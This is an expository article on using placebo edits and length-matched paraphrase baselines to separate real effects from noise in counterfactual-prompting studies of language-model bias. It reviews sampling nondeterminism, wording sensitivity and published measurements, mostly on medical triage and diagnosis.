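# Placebo edits and paraphrase baselines for testing what drives a language model's decisions

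## Why a changed answer does not show what changed it

Counterfactual prompting is a method for finding out which considerations drive a large language model's decisions. Researchers change one thing in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and compare the model's answers before and after. They use the method mostly to look for bias, and sometimes to check whether the reasons a model gives for a decision played any part in it. But answers can also change when researchers reword a prompt without changing its meaning, or run the same prompt again. A raw count of changed answers therefore overstates the influence of the factor being tested.

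One remedy, borrowed from medicine, is to make a *placebo edit*, a change that should not affect the decision, and measure how much the answers change anyway. Researchers make it alongside the *target edit*, which is meant to alter only the factor under test. If the placebo edit is a rewording that preserves the meaning, the amount of answer change it produces is the *paraphrase baseline*.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that shows how much the comparison can matter. The researchers took 919 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical questions that each describe a patient and offer four answers. They kept only questions about diagnosis and removed those where the patient's gender matters clinically. The remaining questions have the same right answer for a man and a woman, so a model that changes its diagnosis with the gender must be wrong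 at least once. The researchers then swapped every gendered word ("he" for "she", "male" for "female") and measured the *flip rate*, which is how often the model's answer differed between the original and edited prompts. The first model they tested, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (a 2025 model that writes out its reasoning before it answers), had a flip rate of 14.9%.

The researchers also left the gender alone and had another model paraphrase one randomly chosen sentence in each question, changing about as large a share of the text as the swap had. This flipped 14.1% of the answers, while the gender swap flipped about one in seven. The difference, roughly 137 questions against 130, could easily be chance (p = 0.272), so the swap's flip rate alone doesn't show that those diagnoses depend on the patient's gender.

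A larger DeepSeek-R1 model, with 70 billion parameters, gave a different result. The gender swap flipped 7.4% of its answers and the paraphrase flipped 6.0% (p = 0.038). The *excess effect*, which is the change under the target edit minus the change under the placebo edit, is 1.4 percentage points. That is about 13 of the 919 questions, compared with 68 from the raw flip rate. Subtracting the baseline therefore removes the smaller model's apparent effect and reduces this one to about a fifth of its raw size.

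The evidence for the remainder is weak, though. Yang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and their p-values are one-sided. Because they tested two models, the usual correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025. The flip rate doesn't meet that threshold, but a finer measure based on the probabilities of the answers does (p = 0.016). For the 8B model, a flip rate of 14.9% is not evidence that gender affects its answers, but the result doesn't prove that the model ignores gender either.

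### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A harmless edit can flip a model's diagnosis, and the way the model computes its answer helps explain why. A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the prompt asks for a yes or a no, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token are the *answer probabilities*. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the answer probabilities also depend on that reasoning, and a difference of one early token can change all the text that follows.

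The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called *temperature*. If the model gives token *i* a raw score z_i, then at temperature T its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature close to zero, the model nearly always outputs the highest-scoring token. Higher temperatures flatten the probability distribution, so less likely tokens are sampled more often.

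How easily an edit flips a model's answer depends heavily on how probable that answer was before the edit. An edit's effect is naturally measured in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability to the other's. Suppose an edit lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 0.2. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.52 before the edit, it now gives it 0.47, and its preferred answer changes. If the probability was 0.95, it drops to 0.94, and the preferred answer stays the same. A flip rate therefore depends on both the strength of the edit's effect and the number of cases where the two answers were almost equally probable, which is one reason even a trivial rewording can flip a fair number of answers.

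The two prompts in a counterfactual test form a *minimal pair*, meaning they differ only in the factor of interest. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a patient who gives her age and sex as "28F" worries about an ache in her arms after sneezing. Her message is 58 tokens long, and changing one of them swaps her gender. The test is "counterfactual" because the second prompt describes the case as it would have been had one fact been different. The researchers attribute any difference in the answer to that fact, but this inference is not valid, even when the edit is a single token.

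### Three sources of a changed answer

A model's answer is a function *f*(*x*, *w*, *u*) of the factor *x* (the patient's gender, say), the wording *w* of the prompt, and the random draw *u* that picks tokens from the model's probabilities. The experimenter wants to know what happens when only *x* changes, but no available comparison changes *x* alone.

| Compared with the original prompt | Random draw | Wording | Factor |
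|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, run again | changes | same | same |
| Placebo edit | changes | changes | same |
| Target edit | changes | changes | changes |

The first row isolates *sampling noise*, the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. This noise can be large even when nothing is wrong. If a model answers "yes" with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.9, which most people would call a fairly confident answer, they disagree 18% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero removes nearly all of this noise.

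Lowering the temperature does not reduce *wording sensitivity*, the variation caused by changes in a prompt's phrasing or formatting that keep its meaning the same. These edits change the model's output probabilities, so even a model with no randomness can give one diagnosis for a "somewhat" intense ache and another for a "fairly" intense one. Sampling noise and wording sensitivity together make up the *noise floor*, which is how much answers change when nothing relevant to the decision has changed.

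In the MedQA experiment, the researchers compared the second and third rows of the table. This comparison doesn't show how much of the 14.1% came from chance and how much from wording. That matters little for the question about gender, because any sampling noise affects both edits alike.

Comparing against reruns alone, as in the first row, takes less work because it requires no rewriting, but it does not control for sensitivity to wording. Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of target edit on two Llama models from Meta, using 100 patient messages and three triage questions, such as whether the patient should come in for a visit. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, model and question, the edit changed the answers by more than repeated sampling could account for. Only two of those 14 also beat the paraphrase baseline. A researcher who checked only against reruns would have credited the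 edited factor with twelve more effects that an ordinary rewording might also have produced. This somewhat exaggerates the difference between the baselines, because the test against paraphrases is also more demanding, and the researchers do not separate the two causes. Still, on this evidence, wording sensitivity is often a bigger problem than random variation between runs.

### Every edit changes the wording along with the factor

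Cleaner wording cannot produce a minimal pair in which only the factor differs, because a model has access to a patient's gender only through words. Any change to *x* therefore requires a change to *w*.

Epidemiologists have a well-developed account of this problem, and they worked it out for surgery. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, consider patients who might have an operation that any of several surgeons could perform. If one surgeon is much better than another, a given patient may survive in the first one's hands and die in the second one's. "What would surgery do for this patient?" then has no single answer. Write Y_j(a, k) for the outcome of patient *j* under treatment *a* in version *k*. The effect of the treatment is well defined only if

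$$Y_j(a, k) = Y_j(a, k') \quad \text{for all versions } k, k' \text{ of } a$$

for every patient and every treatment in the comparison. In words: it must not matter which version a patient gets. Tyler VanderWeele named this condition *treatment variation irrelevance* in 2009. Randomising the patients does not secure it. A perfectly run trial can assign surgery by coin flip and still lump good surgeons together with bad ones.

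A researcher who edits prompts has more control than any clinician, because she can run the identical case with and without the change. This rules out confounding, where a third thing influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. But the same change can still come in several versions. A prompt can convey that a patient is a woman through "28F", "a 28-year-old woman", pronouns, or a first name, which also hints at her age and where her parents came from. If the model responds differently to these, then "the effect of gender on the diagnosis" refers to several different effects.

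Yang and colleagues argue that a researcher can list exactly which tokens an edit changed, but can't specify exactly how the model's processing shifts in response, because the new token brings its own frequency, grammatical ties and associations along with the new gender. Following a 2011 article by Miguel Hernán and VanderWeele, they call this a *compound treatment*, meaning that the target variable comes bundled with the text that carries it. A bigger sample won't help, because ten thousand swaps of "F" for "M" would still measure the combined effect of the gender and the token, only very precisely.

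How much the bundling of a factor with its wording matters depends on what the researchers measure. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that the version of a treatment may be irrelevant to one outcome and relevant to another. For the question "Is this patient male?", the choice of words to convey gender hardly matters, because gender itself affects the answer far more. But when a model makes a close call between two diagnoses and gender should have no effect, the wording may account for the entire change in its answer.

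Yang and colleagues take three possible remedies from this literature. The first is to narrow the intervention until it has only one version, such as studying "surgery by Dr Smith" instead of "surgery", or the replacement of "F" by "M" after an age instead of gender. This makes the claim exact but less interesting, because few people want to know about the letter itself. The second is to express the same factor in many wordings and show that the effect holds across them. I think this gives the most convincing evidence of the three, though it also takes the most prompts. The third is to accept that there are many versions and look for conditions under which an average over them is still meaningful, as a health ministry might compare surgery with radiation across all the surgeons it employs.

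In a placebo comparison, researchers usually write one version of the target edit per case, average over the cases, and check whether the answers moved more than they would have under a harmless edit. Yang and colleagues say that their tests concern the particular wordings used and do not recover the effect of gender as such. The harmless edit serves as a control, so the comparison can show that the target edit did something ordinary rewording does not. This does not estimate a pure effect, but it is much more informative than a raw flip rate.

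### Where placebo tests come from

A placebo was originally a medicine that a doctor knew to be ineffective but prescribed to reassure a worried patient. The word only later came to mean the inert treatment in a drug trial, as *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe) recounts. Laboratory scientists used a similar check, the *negative control*, in which they ran a procedure without its active ingredient. If the result still appeared, something else was producing it. *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) recommended the practice for observational epidemiology, where researchers cannot assign treatments and confounding is a constant risk. In that field, a negative control is an exposure and an outcome that researchers believe have no causal link. A *positive control* is a change known to have an effect, used to show that a test can detect one.

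Economists found that workers who used computers on the job earned more, and one interpretation was that computer skills raised their pay. DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The returns to computer use revisited*, found the same wage gap in three large German surveys, then repeated the analysis for other office equipment. Workers who used calculators, telephones, pens or pencils also earned substantially more, as did those who worked sitting down. Few people believe that pencils raise wages, so the more likely explanation is that better-paid workers have desk jobs. Spitz-Oener (2007), in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, wrote that research on the wage effect of computers had "effectively" come to a halt after the pencil result.

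Nobody seems to know who ran the first placebo test in economics. Dreber, Johannesson and Yang studied the use of placebo tests in leading economics journals and found no standard reference. They found few examples in 2009, then a rapid rise. In political science, Eggers and colleagues found no articles mentioning the term in seven top journals before 2009, and more than 50 in 2021 alone.

The closest analogue to the paraphrase baseline comes from a dispute over whether shark attacks cost Woodrow Wilson votes in 1916. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that New Jersey's beach counties turned against Wilson more than the state's other counties did, and blamed a series of attacks that summer. They put the probability of so large a gap arising by chance at about 0.01. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall repeated the analysis for 593 combinations of state and election year without any shark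 attacks. Eggers and colleagues report that the method found a "significant" effect in 27% of them, rather than the expected 5% or so, and that in 32% the estimated effect was larger than the original one. Votes in coastal and inland counties often diverge even without shark attacks. The elections without attacks showed what the method finds when the supposed cause is absent, and paraphrases provide the same comparison for an edited prompt.

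Eggers and colleagues argue that for a placebo test to be informative, the treatment must have no effect in the placebo analysis, and that analysis must resemble the original closely enough to share its flaws. For prompts, this means that a placebo edit should preserve the meaning while disturbing the text much as the target edit does, which is why Yang and colleagues matched the two for length. Calculating an excess effect by subtracting the placebo result from the main one requires a stronger assumption, that the flaws are equally large in both.

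### Where a paraphrase differs from a drug placebo

The prompt experiment is better than a drug trial in one respect, because a researcher can test the same case with the original prompt, the target edit and the placebo edit, each in a fresh run, and compare all three. In a drug trial, each patient has only one course of illness and gets either the drug or the placebo. The prompt experiment also has no counterpart to a patient's hope of getting well, which a sugar pill is meant to hold constant.

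The two arms are much less well matched than in a drug trial, however. A drug placebo is the same pill without the active ingredient, but nobody can write a gender swap that leaves out the gender. In the message about sneezing, the target edit changed the patient's sex, while the placebo edit changed "somewhat" to "fairly" elsewhere in the text. Both edits changed one token, but a model might be more sensitive to any change in the line with the patient's details than to a change of adverb. The target edit would then change the answer more often than the placebo edit, even if gender had little to do with it.

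The opposite error, missing a real effect, is also possible. A chemist can confirm that a sugar pill contains no drug, but no test can confirm that an edit leaves the meaning unchanged. Yang and colleagues concede that no rewording of a clinical case is guaranteed to preserve its meaning, since small changes can shift the emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. For example, a "fairly" intense ache may be slightly worse than the one in the original case. If the placebo edit carries medical information, some of the answers it changes are reasonable responses to a different case. The baseline is then too high and can hide a real effect of the target edit.

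*Correction: in the paragraph on the three remedies, the sentence beginning "That gives the most convincing evidence" should read: "That gives the most convincing evidence of the three, and it also takes the most prompts."*

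## How far answers move when nothing relevant has changed

Researchers have measured noise floors by rerunning prompts unchanged, reformatting them, rewording them and adding irrelevant sentences. The share of answers that changed ranges from none to most. This range reflects both real differences between models and tasks and differences in how the researchers counted changes.

### Rerunning the same prompt

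Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to identical prompts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces this to the way servers do arithmetic. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the last digits of a model's token scores vary with traffic.

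These tiny differences change the output only when two tokens have nearly equal scores, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also explains. Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, at temperature zero. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The full 1,000-token responses included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

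When the company's engineers kept the order of the additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. This change slows the model down. In a separate test on a smaller model, it lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. Researchers who run an open model on their own hardware can therefore remove this noise if they accept slower runs, but those who use a company's server depend on what the company offers.

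Like the effect of an edit, this noise matters most when the decision is close. A small disturbance δ in the log-odds of an answer with probability p changes that probability by about

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

At p = 0.5 the probability changes by a quarter of δ, and at p = 0.99 by about a hundredth of δ. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found this pattern in four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They ran ten questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, 50 times each alongside varying sets of other prompts. The raw scores varied by similar amounts at all probability levels, but the probabilities moved noticeably only between about 0.1 and 0.9. For roughly 90% of the token probabilities they recorded, the highest and lowest values over the 50 runs differed by less than 0.01%.

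For a one-word answer, temperature zero removes nearly all the sampling noise. Longer answers are less stable because they contain many more tokens where two candidates might be almost tied. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at zero and the random seed fixed. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to 99.6% of 250 logic puzzles, but to only half of 100 college mathematics questions. For Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, the figure on the same mathematics questions was 7%. Models were generally less consistent when they wrote more.

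Those figures are well above the rate at which two runs disagree, because a question counts as stable only if all ten runs give the same answer. If one run in ten differs, the question counts as unstable, even though two runs picked at random would disagree only 20% of the time. Atil and colleagues warn that parts of their answer-extraction code were hard-coded, which may affect the results. When they ran the smaller of their two Llama models on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, its output was deterministic, which fits the explanation about batching.

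### Formatting, and the way researchers score answers

The best-known measurements of formatting effects come from an earlier generation of models. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a procedure that samples plausible formats for the same task, varying details such as spacing and punctuation, and reports the range of accuracy they produce. For LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. A format's performance on one model also poorly predicted its performance on another.

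Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions, the option labels and the way the prompt asked for an answer. They scored the responses with a conventional method and with another language model, which judged whether each response meant the same as the correct answer. Conventional scoring compares the probabilities of fixed answer strings or searches the response for an expected pattern, so it can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form.

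The scoring method strongly affected how much accuracy varied across templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under conventional scoring. With a model as the judge, its average accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point across templates. On a mathematics benchmark where the conventional scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, accuracy varied little under either method.

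A model's accuracy can stay the same while its answers change. If a new template makes a model lose five questions and gain five others, ten answers have changed but the accuracy hasn't. Hua and colleagues had people check the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark, using one model per benchmark and all 12 templates. The 12 responses to a question were either all correct or all incorrect for 73% of the questions overall, 88% of the short factual questions, and 52% of the questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. For the other 27% overall, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others.

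Hua and colleagues read this as evidence that templates have minimal impact, which is reasonable if the goal is to rank models. For counterfactual prompting, where researchers count changed answers case by case, 27% is a considerable noise floor. The figure overstates the flip rate between any two templates, for the same reason as the ten-run figures above, but it excludes all switches from one wrong answer to another.

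The scoring problem should also be smaller in a typical counterfactual test than in these benchmarks. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that models grading other models' work pick from a small set of fixed labels, so a scorer can't miss a correct answer because of unusual phrasing. The same holds for a yes-or-no question about whether a patient should visit a clinic. The target and placebo edits also usually change only the description of the case, so the model sees the same answer format throughout.

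### Paraphrases of different lengths

The noise floor depends on how much text a paraphrase changes, which can range from one adverb to the whole prompt. Yang and colleagues tested this with the 100 patient messages from their triage experiments. They had GPT-5.2 paraphrase each message at five levels, changing about 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 60% of the tokens, and gave the paraphrases to Llama 3.1 8B.

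Between the lightest and the heaviest paraphrases, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage the problem at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient should come in for a visit. The flip rate stayed flat on the third question, whether the patient needed resources such as lab tests or a referral. The model had answered "yes" to that question for 99 of the 100 original messages, and rewording rarely changed such a one-sided result. The flat rate therefore reflects the question more than the model's general steadiness.

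With 100 messages, a flip rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the experiment can't establish the exact shape of the curve. The overall rise is more believable because it appears on both questions where the flip rate had room to rise. Changing twelve times as many tokens led to only about two and a half times as many flips, so even a light paraphrase produces a noise floor worth measuring. A flip rate for paraphrasing is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the text changed.

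Rewording the instructions can matter as much as rewording the case. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of responses under two sets of instructions with the same meaning. Each model judged ten questions, 20 times per set. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was the same under both sets for eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's for seven. A majority over 20 trials averages out most of the sampling noise, so wording probably accounts for most of the disagreement. However, ten questions is a very small sample, and one set also added step-by-step instructions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats that kind of restructuring as a new measuring instrument, and counts only typos, line breaks and synonym swaps as minor edits.

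Some paraphrases also change the meaning, and human checkers can estimate how many. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) paraphrased questions from BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether models fall back on stereotypes. They first had people check a sample of paraphrases by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The checkers accepted between 64% and 92%, depending on which model wrote the paraphrases and the type of rewording. When the nine models in the study answered paraphrased questions, accuracy became lower or more variable for almost all of them.

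Many of the rejected paraphrases only sounded unnatural or broke the instructions. But about 45% of the rejected synonym swaps changed the meaning, or around 7% of all GPT-4o's synonym paraphrases and 13% of DeepSeek's. One of the five types of rewording put the text into African American English. This can preserve the literal content but give the model information about the speaker, so a changed answer could be a response to race.

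### Adding an irrelevant sentence

Researchers can also put irrelevant text in front of a prompt without rewording it. Yang and colleagues added "A family member came with me to the appointment" to the patient messages and asked the two Llama models, "Is this patient male?" The added sentence flipped about 6% of the 8B model's answers and none of the 70B model's. For comparison, raising the patient's age by one year flipped none of the 8B model's answers, and a paraphrase as long as the gender swap flipped about 3%.

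Mentioning that a relative was present changed the model's answer about the patient's sex in six messages out of 100. The added sentence doesn't mention sex, so these flips are among the experiment's clearest cases of an answer changing for no relevant reason. The same sentence is a less certain placebo for the triage questions, because a patient who brings a relative might be more seriously ill.

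The added sentence also changes a message much less than a heavy rewrite does. Two of the target edits in the triage experiment rewrote the messages extensively, one to make the patient sound uncertain and the other to add colourful language. The paraphrases that Yang and colleagues made to match these edits flipped the 8B model's answers about managing at home more often than the added sentence did, by 12 and 9 percentage points. Using the sentence as the placebo for those edits would have produced much larger excess effects.

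### Alignment evaluations

Most of these measurements concern exam questions or yes-or-no decisions. Evaluations of honesty or *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, usually use longer responses graded by another model, and both the responses and the grading can add noise. In 2026, participants in an AI safety training programme spent five days testing how much rewording affects evaluations of honesty, sycophancy and attempts at persuasion.

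One study used GPT-4o-mini to write 26 variations of each prompt, ranging from typos and formatting changes to shifts in tone and framing, and ran them on 14 models. Each model answered the original prompt 20 times and each variation four times. The study then compared the change in score after a variation with the change between reruns of the original. In the sycophancy evaluation, almost every model's score changed more after a variation than between reruns. Most models showed the same pattern for honesty and persuasion, but less clearly.

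Beyond that, the results were inconsistent. A variation that raised one model's score often had no effect on another's, and effects in one evaluation didn't carry over to the next. The participants had expected changes of tone to matter more than typos, but the results didn't show this. Presenting the prompt as hypothetical did consistently raise sycophancy scores, but it is a doubtful placebo because it slightly changes the task.

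The project's small size partly explains its messy results. It used only seven original prompts (two for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy), so an oddity in one prompt could dominate a model's result. It also ran each variation only four times. If a model behaves dishonestly half the time, its average over four runs has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points from chance alone. The project provides some evidence that wording affects these evaluations beyond sampling noise, but not a usable estimate of how much.

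### Whether larger and newer models are steadier

Larger models are often steadier on short decisions, but not reliably enough for a researcher to assume a low noise floor. The clearest evidence that they are steadier comes from the two Llama 3.1 models in the triage experiments. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each original message and ten to each edited one, at a temperature of 0.7. All 20 answers agreed on 73 to 93 of the 100 messages for the 70B model, depending on the question and the edit, and on 20 to 90 for the 8B model. The larger model's answers to repeated prompts varied less in every comparison.

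The 70B model in the MedQA experiment also had roughly half the 8B model's flip rate, under both the gender swap and the paraphrase. The models differed in more than size, though. The 8B model was built on Alibaba's Qwen and the 70B model on Llama.

A model whose answers vary less between reruns can be just as sensitive to the factor under test. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in the question about managing at home, the answers of the two Llama models moved by nearly the same amount. But the 70B model's answers varied less than half as much between reruns as the 8B model's, so only the 70B model's shift could be distinguished from sampling noise. Comparing the two significance tests alone would suggest that only the larger model reacted.

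The results of Atil and colleagues are more mixed. This is the percentage of questions to which each model gave the same answer in all ten runs at temperature zero:

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 96.4 | 99.6 | 96.0 | 98.4 |
| Logical deduction | 84.4 | 99.6 | 85.2 | 97.2 |
| Humorous name edits | 66.0 | 95.2 | 88.4 | 94.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 62.8 | 63.2 | 58.8 | 66.4 |
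| Public relations | 87.3 | 92.7 | 96.4 | 81.8 |
| European history | 94.5 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 73.3 |
| Professional accounting | 91.1 | 66.7 | 89.0 | 69.5 |
| College mathematics | 89.0 | 50.0 | 22.0 | 25.0 |

GPT-4o was steadier than the older GPT-3.5 on five of the eight tasks, and Llama 3 70B was steadier than the smaller Llama 3 model on five. On accounting, both stronger models were much less steady.

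Answer length may be part of the reason. GPT-3.5 gave identical text in all ten runs for 76% of the mathematics questions, which suggests very short answers, while GPT-4o never did. GPT-4o's median accuracy was also higher, at 69% against 38%. It probably wrote out more of its working, which helped it get the problems right but gave its runs more chances to diverge. The same trade-off could affect newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

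Larger models don't seem to have less numerical noise. Fu and colleagues compared four versions of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and found that token probabilities varied by similar amounts in all of them. If larger models change their answers less often, a likelier reason is that fewer of their decisions are close. That would also explain why their advantage varies by task, since a model can have few close decisions in navigation but many in accounting.

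There is less evidence about wording. Sclar and colleagues found that sensitivity to format persisted in larger models. In the project on alignment evaluations, 14 models chosen to span a wide range of capability showed no clear relationship between capability and sensitivity to rewording. The one exception was the hypothetical framing, which affected the sycophancy scores of weaker models more, though a few weak Llama models seemed to account for that trend. A noise floor measured on an older model or a different question is therefore a poor substitute for a new measurement.

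### People's answers shift with wording too

Survey researchers have long known that people's answers depend on how a question is asked. Answers can change with the order of the options, or when researchers ask whether the government should "forbid" something instead of whether it should "allow" it. Since people are also sensitive to wording, it would be odd to expect language models to have a noise floor of zero.

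In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether nine models react to changes in survey questions the way people do. Some changes were known to shift human responses, while others, such as typos, don't noticeably affect people. The models generally failed to reproduce the human pattern, and even those that shifted in the same direction as people reacted to the changes that people ignore. The result may not hold for current models, but the study offers a useful standard for an edit that shouldn't matter, which is that people don't noticeably react to it.

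Survey experiments usually give different wordings to different groups of people, because someone who has just answered a question will remember it. They can show that the average response moved, but not how many people would have changed their answer. If as many people would have switched from yes to no as from no to yes, the average would stay the same. These experiments therefore don't provide a human flip rate to compare with a model's.

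## Choosing and building the placebo edit

A placebo edit should share everything with the target edit except the factor under test. Suppose the target edit replaces one word in the line that gives a patient's age and sex. The ideal placebo would replace one word in the same line with an equally common one, without giving the model new information about the patient. Any other difference between the two edits could also explain a difference in their flip rates.

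No edit meets this standard completely. Researchers have used several kinds of placebo, each of which resembles the target edit in some ways and differs in others:

| Placebo edit | Example | What it holds constant | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting change | A doubled space | Every word, and so the meaning | The effect of replacing a word |
| Matched paraphrase | "somewhat" becomes "fairly" | The facts of the case and the amount of text changed | The position and kind of word; the meaning may shift slightly |
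| Fixed irrelevant sentence | "A family member came with me to the appointment" | The original text | The size and place of the change; the sentence may be informative |
| Swap of an irrelevant attribute | One hobby for another | The kind of change, since one personal detail replaces another | Whatever the detail suggests about class or skills |
| Swap within the same group | "Keisha" becomes "Aaliyah" | The race and gender, the position and the kind of word | The other associations of each name |
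| Trivial numerical change | Age 28 becomes 29 | The size of the change, and its position if the target is nearby | The effect of replacing a word; some ages are thresholds |

### Placebos that imitate the target edit

Swapping names within the same group is a suitable placebo for studies that signal race or gender through names. Replacing "Emily" with "Lakisha" changes the group, but it also changes the spelling, the frequency of the name and any associations with age or class. Replacing "Emily" with "Anne" changes only the particular name. In an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used same-group names as one placebo and hobbies or comparable neighbourhoods as another. When a study doesn't use names, changing "28F" to "28, female" edits the text in the same place as a gender swap but keeps the patient's gender the same.

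In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked five models to assign emergency patients to one of five levels of urgency. Their main edit changed both the patient's gender and first name, and it flipped 12.0% of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers over 9,346 cases. Replacing only the name with another of the same race and gender, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", flipped 9.9%. Changing the gender as well therefore added only about two percentage points.

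Even those two points may be noise. In another condition, Young and Matthews deleted the name, age and gender from both versions of each case. This should have made the two prompts identical, yet DeepSeek's answers differed in 11.9% of the pairs at a temperature of zero. If the prompts were identical, rerunning the model produces about as many flips as swapping the gender does. The gender swap did affect the direction of the flips, however. When the ratings differed, the female version received the less urgent one about twice as often as the male version (2.15 to 1), while the flips in the pairs without those details were evenly split.

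With Google's Gemini-3-Flash, the same-group name swap flipped 18.5% of answers and the combined swap only 11.7%, so the placebo seems to have had the larger effect. This is probably because Young and Matthews ran the original cases and the combined swap on one company's service and the name swap on another's. They don't appear to have rerun the originals on the second service, so the name comparison also includes any difference between the services. All three edits they ran on the second service flipped between 18% and 19% of the answers, whatever the edit changed. A placebo therefore has to match the target edit in how researchers run it, as well as in its text.

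A same-group swap also controls only for the kind of cue the study uses. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues, who ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. If swapping names between groups changes a model's responses more than swapping names within a group, the model is responding to something that the names of one group share. It might respond differently to a dialect or an explicit statement of race.

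Swapping hobbies is riskier, because employers may care about them. Rowing and fishing are both irrelevant to most jobs, but they can suggest different social backgrounds, and captaining a team suggests leadership. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of ethnic cues in anonymised résumés, acknowledges that hobbies and activities can stand in for qualities relevant to the job. The study therefore included a further test in which the résumés differed only in the applicants' languages, using jobs with no stated language requirement. The models still favoured some groups over others. This supports the study's main finding, but it also shows how hard it is to find a personal detail with no bearing on a hiring decision.

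Changing an age from 28 to 29 is close to a gender swap in "28F", since both edits alter the same few characters. Yang and colleagues used this change to check their method. When they asked the smaller Llama model whether the patient was male, the age change had no detectably larger effect than a paraphrase on four of their five measures, and was borderline on the other (p = 0.046). For other questions, a one-year change can matter, since going from 17 to 18 makes a patient an adult and going from 64 to 65 can change a medical risk score. The edit may also be too small, because replacing a number with its neighbour probably disturbs a sentence less than replacing a word does.

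### Matching the length of the edit

Many target edits, such as rewriting a message to make the patient sound unsure, have no obvious same-group version. A paraphrase can serve as the placebo for almost any edit, but the researcher has to decide how much of the text to reword. Flip rates rise with the share of tokens changed, so Yang and colleagues match the paraphrase's share to the target edit's.

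They measure the size of an edit by its *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Here the sequences are tokens. If *p* is the original prompt, *p′* is the prompt after the target edit and |*p*| is the number of tokens in the original, the size of the edit is

$$r = \frac{d(p, p')}{|p|}$$

The message about sneezing has 58 tokens, and the gender swap substitutes one of them, so *r* is 1/58, or 1.7%. The ratio can exceed 100% because an edit can insert more tokens than the original contained.

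The researchers then build the paraphrase as follows:

1. They ask GPT-5.2 to reword the original prompt, preserving its meaning and changing about the same share of tokens.
2. They measure the share that it actually changed.
3. If this is more than 0.5 percentage points from the target, they tell the model the measured figure and ask it to try again, up to 50 times.
4. If no attempt comes within the tolerance, they keep the closest one that changed less than the target.
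5. In the few cases where every attempt changed too much, they start again and ask for synonym replacements only.

The researchers repeat this for every combination of message and target edit, because the same edit can change 2% of one message and 6% of another. Different models also split text into tokens differently, so in a separate experiment on pain treatment, they made a new set of paraphrases for each model's tokenizer.

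In a prompt of fewer than 200 tokens, one token is more than 0.5% of the text, so a paraphrase is within the tolerance only if it changes exactly as many tokens as the target edit. For the gender swap in the sneezing message, GPT-5.2 did this on its first attempt by replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

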